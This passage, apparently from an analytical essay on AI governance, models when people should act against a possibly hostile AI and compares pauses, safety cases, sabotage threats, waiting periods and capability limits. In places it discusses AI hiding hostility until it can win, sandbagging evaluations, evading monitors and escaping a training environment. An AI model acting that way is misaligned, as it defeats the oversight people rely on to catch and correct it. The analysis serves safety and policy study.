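The value of q depends on timing. Suppose that people who haven't yet recognised the AI's hostility have the same chance of doing so every month, and that it takes them m months on average. If the AI passes the point of no return after T months and a response takes r months, they have T − r months to recognise the danger. Their chance of managing it is

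q = 1 − exp(−(T − r)/m)

if T is greater than r. Otherwise q is zero, because even immediate recognition would come too late.

An AI that starts with one ten-thousandth of the resources it needs is 13.3 doublings from the point of no return. If m = 6 months, r = 1 month, p = 0.1, s = 0.9 and c = 0.02, the better choice for this AI depends on how fast its resources double.

| Doubling time | Point of no return | Chance that waiting works (q) | Highest price worth paying for early action | Better choice |
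|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 13 days | 0 | 0.09 | Act early |
| 1 week | 3.1 months | 0.29 | 0.06 | Act early |
| 19 days | 8.3 months | 0.70 | 0.02 | About equal |
| 1 month | 13.3 months | 0.87 | 0.003 | Wait |
| 2 months | 26.6 months | 0.99 | Below 0 | Wait |

In the bottom row, waiting is better even if early action has no drawbacks, because a late response is more likely to work. This result is partly artificial because it ignores that people whose early action fails could often still respond late. If their late response has the same chance q of working, early action is worth up to p × s × (1 − q), or about 0.012 with monthly doubling and 0.064 with weekly doubling. It is still better to wait in the monthly case and act early in the weekly one. But a failed early attempt may drive projects into secrecy, as the bombing of Osirak seems to have done. If secrecy left a late response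 no chance of working, the original formula would be correct.

Someone who puts p at 1% should wait at every growth rate in the table, since early action would be worth at most 0.009 even if waiting always failed. At Carlsmith's 25%, early action is worth up to 0.15 with weekly doubling but only 0.007 with monthly doubling. So disagreement about how likely AI is to be hostile matters most if its resources would grow quickly.

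Better preparation can also make waiting the better choice. With weekly doubling, if people recognised hostility after one month on average instead of six, and responded within a week, waiting would work about 94% of the time.

People don't know the doubling time in advance. If they thought there was a 30% chance of weekly doubling and a 70% chance of monthly doubling, the expected benefit of early action would be about 0.02, the same as its downside in the example. They could therefore have good reason to act early even if they believed growth would probably be slow.

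A harm of 0.02 is also very large if losing means that everyone dies. It is equivalent to 160 million deaths, counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today. A pivotal act that risked nuclear war might do that much harm. A six-month pause in training would probably do far less, but it would also be less likely to work. Suppose a pause does 0.001 of harm, prevents the hostile AI 30% of the time and leaves the chances of a late response unchanged. A pause that effective is justified if its harm is no more than 0.004 with monthly doubling or 0.021 with weekly doubling, so it is a good choice in both cases, even when a more drastic act isn't.

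### Hidden hostility and repeated threats

The formula for q assumes that people have the same chance of recognising the danger each month. An AI planning a treacherous turn may give them almost no chance until it can win. In that case q is close to zero at any growth rate, and early action is worth up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. People should then act early even if the AI's resources take a year to double, because they would learn almost nothing by waiting.

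With monthly doubling, waiting stops being the better choice once about a fifth of hostile AIs can hide perfectly.

Waiting also looks worse when more than one hostile AI appears. A late response that works 87% of the time against each of ten independent hostile systems has only a

0.87¹⁰ ≈ 25%

chance of stopping all of them. The systems would probably not be independent. Defenders might learn from each attack, and if every success halved their chance of failing next time, they would have about a 76% chance of stopping all ten. But a weakness that let one AI through could also remain open to the next.

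Early action has the same problem if people have to repeat it. Ten separate attempts that each work 90% of the time have only a 35% chance of all succeeding. A pivotal act is attractive because it is supposed to replace all ten with a single attempt that has a 90% chance of success. Sabotaging one rival's data centre would also come before a hostile AI existed, but it wouldn't have this advantage.

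### What theories of preventive war add

States have faced a similar choice when a rival was growing stronger. Suppose two states dispute a territory, and state A has an 80% chance of winning a war over it now but only a 40% chance next year. Each side's losses in a war would equal a tenth of the territory's value, so A can expect to gain 70% of that value by fighting now. Next year, state B could expect to gain 50% by fighting, so it would refuse any settlement that gave A more than half. B could promise A more today, but it would have no reason to keep that promise next year. A may therefore attack even though both states would prefer a peaceful deal.

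Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that when a state quickly becomes much stronger, the cause is usually a decision to invest in weapons rather than economic growth. A rival that can see the investment can threaten to attack if it continues, and when the decision to invest is perfectly visible, this threat deters it and peace prevails. But if a state might be arming in secret, its rivals may attack without conclusive evidence, as the United States and its allies did in 2003 when they invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.

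The simple model treats p as fixed, but developers can react to threats. If governments could see every large training run and credibly threatened to stop dangerous ones, fewer developers would start dangerous runs, and governments would seldom need to use force. This is a strong argument for inspecting data centres before anyone has a reason to attack one.

However, inspectors can see a data centre much more easily than an AI's goals. A developer might comply with every rule and still build a hostile AI by accident. Deterrence works on the people who decide whether to build an AI, and they may not know that it will be hostile.

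Uncertainty about future power can make war less likely, because a state that isn't sure it will decline has less reason to attack now. *Peaceful Uncertainty* starts from the fact that states cannot know how the balance of power will change and must estimate it from past and present strength. It finds that earlier models predict too many wars because they leave this uncertainty out.

This is a weaker reason for patience with AI, because past strength is a poor guide to a system whose resources grow exponentially.

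### Waiting in order to learn

Economists have studied a different reason to delay. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers decisions such as whether to develop an area of wilderness. People who preserve it now can still develop it later, but they can't undo development, so preserving it has extra value if they expect to learn more. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

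Suppose a company could build a powerful AI that would be worth 10 units if it were friendly and cost 50 if it were hostile. With a 10% chance of hostility, building it now has an expected value of

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

If the company waits a year, the benefit of a friendly AI falls to 9. If researchers learn in that year how to tell whether the AI would be hostile, the company can choose to build it only if it would be friendly, and the expected value rises by 4.1 units, to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If researchers learn nothing and the company builds the AI anyway, the expected value falls by 0.9, to 3.1.

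Both sides of the timing dispute can use this reasoning. Waiting avoids an attack on projects that might be harmless, but it lets developers take the irreversible step of creating an AI that nobody may be able to stop. Pausing development postpones that step, while destroying every chip in the world would also be hard to reverse. The theory therefore favours early, reversible measures, provided that people learn something in the meantime.

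It is less clear how much they would learn. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information about the consequences of development would arrive with time, whether or not anyone went ahead. But researchers learn much of what they know about AI by building it, so a long pause would deprive them of some evidence. They could still study existing models, as Anthropic did after the summer's break-ins. If the missing evidence concerned what a much more capable AI would do, and such an AI would hide its aims, people would learn little from building it until it was too late.

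People also disagree about whether a pause could be undone. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), a co-founder of AI Impacts, thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low. Grace compares people who fear a permanent stop to someone who is on fire but doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. A technology this useful would be hard to forget. Grace also thinks overregulating AI would do tiny harm compared with underregulating it, and expects badly designed rules mostly to cause more delay.

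The LessWrong user wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause now would mean never building superintelligence, and considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In wolajacy's view, AI progress depends on cheaper computing in the long run and enormous investment in the short run, so a pause would scare investors away and the lost momentum would be hard to regain. If stopping AI for good were as bad as losing to it, c would be 1, and early action could never be worthwhile in the model.

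This argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. If investment fell to a tenth of its former level while the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled every two years, cheaper computing alone would make up the difference in about seven years. A seven-year delay would still be a serious loss, but a much smaller one than never building the technology.

### Acting on something easier to see

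Most proposals that fall between a pivotal act and a late response avoid the problem of recognising hostility by using a different trigger, such as an AI's abilities or the amount of computing power a company uses.

| Proposal | What sets it off | Does it require proof of hostility? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then commitment | A test finds a dangerous ability | No | The test misses the ability, or the company doesn't keep its promise |
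| Safety case | A company can't convince auditors that its model is safe | No | Auditors approve a dangerous model under pressure |
| Conditional treaty | An event that governments have agreed on | Only if they choose such an event | Governments dispute whether it has happened |
| Threat of sabotage | A rival state's bid for dominance | No | Spies miss the bid, or the sabotage starts a war |
| Waiting period | A company trains a much more capable model | No | The period is too short to reveal a hidden problem |
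| Cap on research computing | A fixed date | No | Companies hide their computing, or the delay is wasted |
| Limit on superintelligence | AI reaches an agreed level relative to people | No | The measure misses dangerous abilities, or nobody enforces the limit |

### Ability thresholds and promises to stop

In an if-then commitment, a company promises to put specified safeguards in place, or stop, if its AI develops a certain ability. For example, it might promise not to release a model that can help an amateur build a biological weapon until it has made that help very hard to obtain. Testers need to find out only what the model can do, which is easier than finding out what it would do with more power. However, a model could fail the tests on purpose to seem weak.

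A threshold also requires someone to stop in time. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) distinguishes the ability to evaluate risk from the ability to restrain development when safety requires it. A company could run excellent tests and still be unable to stop because its competitors would overtake it.

The threshold must be low enough to allow for the time it takes to detect a dangerous ability and stop. Suppose the ability doubles every four months, a company tests for it every three months, and stopping takes another month. The ability could then double after crossing the threshold and before the company stops, so the threshold should be no higher than half the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every month, it could grow 16-fold in the same time, and the threshold would have to be a sixteenth of the dangerous level. The company would then be stopping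 while its models still looked harmless, which is hard to justify to shareholders.

Westover (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, compares relying on this kind of trigger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. The brakes may work more slowly than expected, even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, where Westover makes the comparison, criticises a stricter rule. Before deploying a model, a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are unconvinced, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their concerns.

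This rule reverses the burden of proof, so an AI that behaved well in every test would not automatically pass. But nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that an AI capable of being dangerous is safe. Westover expects auditors to rely on debatable judgements under strong pressure to let companies continue, and thinks they would end up approving dangerous development.

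Westover would object even if the auditors were never wrong about a deployment. A company that never released a dangerous model could still lose its weights or its research to thieves, who might run the model themselves. Companies would also have a reason to avoid difficult tests, since a model that misbehaved in one could delay them by months. Without AISI's hacking test and Anthropic's own, people would know much less about how Mythos 5 behaves under pressure.

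These are good reasons not to rely on safety cases alone, but they don't show that safety cases are useless. In the simple model, even an audit that caught 30% of hostile systems could be worth doing, as long as people didn't treat a pass as proof of safety and cancel other precautions.

### A treaty that takes effect later

Governments could sign a treaty now that would restrict AI only after a specified event, such as an AI escaping its developer's control, a model passing an ability threshold, or enough other countries joining. The MIRI draft would instead impose its limits as soon as the coalition was in place.

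A conditional treaty requires less of governments that don't yet believe AI is dangerous, because a government that expects no disaster loses little by agreeing to stop after one. Making the treaty depend on other countries joining would also protect a government from being the only one to stop. Officials could arrange inspections beforehand, which would shorten the response delay.

But governments might dispute whether the event had occurred. A country whose company had lost control of an AI would be embarrassed to admit it, and might hope to recapture the AI quietly. Its rivals might suspect it of hiding a successful secret project. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed steps by the White House to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline could carry some of this information, but only if the country with the incident chose to use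 it.

Promises to stop later are also hard to believe. Westover argues that accepting a costly slowdown now shows that a company is serious and makes coordination much easier, while a pause triggered by danger could surprise everyone and leave too little time for an international agreement. The same is true of governments. A treaty signed in advance would save some time, but only if its members had practised carrying it out.

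Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, would reverse the order. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and even then as slowly as it could without falling behind. The pause would not depend on evidence about any particular AI.

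### Threats to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can already restrain each other through what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, others can sabotage its projects, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage should deter every state from making such a bid.

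The trigger is what the rival state is attempting, so nobody has to prove that its AI would be hostile. This makes it easier to decide to act, but friendly projects would also be targets.

Critics doubt that states could detect a bid for dominance in time. A large data centre is visible from space, but it looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or training a superintelligence. A research breakthrough might not be visible at all. Companies can also spread their computing among many sites, so destroying one achieves little. And states have never agreed on what would count as a bid for dominance, so one could cross a rival's red line without knowing it.

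Deterrence can fail even when spies usually succeed. Suppose a state would gain ten times as much from a secret project as it would lose if a rival sabotaged it. The state is better off trying unless the chance of sabotage exceeds 10/11, or about 91%, and few intelligence services could promise that.

Debs and Monteiro's theory suggests that the threat of sabotage may keep the peace when projects are visible, but that a state that fears a secret project has a reason to strike on weak evidence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's idea would therefore work better alongside inspections. However, the threat of sabotage also gives states a reason to refuse inspections, since a list of their data centres would show rivals what to attack.

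Westover and Lifland both keep measures to slow China down as a fallback in case an international agreement fails. Westover explicitly includes sabotage, which would give the United States a longer lead to use for safety work. Sabotage used this way differs from deterrence, because the United States would carry it out even if its threats had failed to change anyone's mind. Whether it gained enough time would depend on how quickly China rebuilt and whether China retaliated with sabotage of its own.

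### Amodei's proposal to slow the frontier

On 30 November 2026, two leading AI companies published proposals for slowing or limiting AI before anyone had shown a particular system to be hostile. Amodei's essay proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Governments could block a model's release, or even its training and internal use, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

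Amodei wants such decisions to follow a well-defined administrative process rather than arbitrary and secretive judgements. Anthropic had also criticised the June withdrawal on these grounds. Lifland agrees that governments should have this power but thinks contested judgements are unavoidable while the science of assessing risk is so immature.

The most novel part of the plan is a waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve the next generation for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the period substantially. Amodei wants to prevent successive generations of AI from each building the next without people understanding or intervening. Training the new model would be enough to start the waiting period, however well the model behaved.

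A waiting period gives people time to examine each model before it shapes the next one. If recognising a hostile AI took six months on average, as in the simple model, the chance of recognising it would be about 28% within 60 days and 39% within 90 days. The six-month period that Westover suggests as one stopgap would raise the chance to 63%. None of these periods would help much against an AI that could hide for years. The rule also only delays a model's use in shaping its successor, so a hostile AI could still try to escape during the wait.

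Anthropic will experiment with a shorter version. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that when a model advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on improving future models. In the simple model, 14 days would be enough to recognise a hostile AI about 7% of the time.

Amodei also announced a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage of training, for Anthropic's next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he explains that the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead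 of Chinese models.

The AI Futures Project estimates that these steps would buy less time than their length suggests.

| Step | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining, while other research continues | 2–3 days until dangerous abilities arrive |
| 14-day waiting period throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
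| 60–90-day waiting period for every improved model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months respectively |

Lifland warns that the estimates for the longer waiting period are very uncertain, and thinks the 2–3 day estimate is slightly too low. The pretraining delay gains so little time because Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. The extra work on alignment could also help, even if the AI arrived on the same date. If it reduced the chance of hostility from 10% to 9%, the chance of losing with weekly doubling would fall from about 7.1% to 6.4%.

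Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This commitment is also conditional, but it has no stated test for when the company should change its mind.

Lifland's main objection is that making the risk very small would take many years, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If he is right, American legislation could use up the lead without solving the problem, and only an international agreement would give researchers enough time. If alignment needs only another six months, Amodei's approach could be enough. Neither of them can show how long alignment will take, which matters more than the exact length of the waiting period.

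A cap on computing for research would slow progress more. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and that independent auditors check the figures. Companies would then move computing from research on more capable AI to serving customers and safety research. In the paper's example, a company spends 64% of its computing on research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the takeoff by about a year.

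The cap would not depend on tests of any model, so an AI couldn't avoid it by behaving well, but companies might avoid it by disguising research as customer service. Larsen and Dean also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to set up something more durable.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's proposal. It proposes limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, to keep people in control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

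The limits would apply whether or not an AI was hostile. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes Altman and Brockman's reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This avoids having to tell friendly systems from hostile ones, but it would also restrict the friendly AGI that might otherwise defend people. If every careful company stayed below the limit and a hostile AI outside their control exceeded it, the defenders could be outmatched.

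*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This fits the timing problem well because, in the simple model, waiting is reasonable only while people have a good chance of recognising hostility. They should therefore stop waiting before they lose that chance, even if every model still seems friendly. But people may not notice that their monitoring has stopped working, because a monitor produces no alert when a model evades it.

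OpenAI suggests measuring progress with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. A company can calculate the score easily, and to appear less capable, a model would have to predict text badly on purpose.

Perplexity doesn't directly measure the abilities that would make an AI dangerous. Further training can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more dangerous.

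The larger gap is enforcement. Constantin notes that the proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check that companies obey it or give a penalty for those that don't. Downes (2026), in the brief commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Altman and Brockman do describe one pause that they say hurt OpenAI competitively. In September, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. OpenAI paused after something had visibly gone wrong, whereas Anthropic's later delay came before any incident. Each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to continue.
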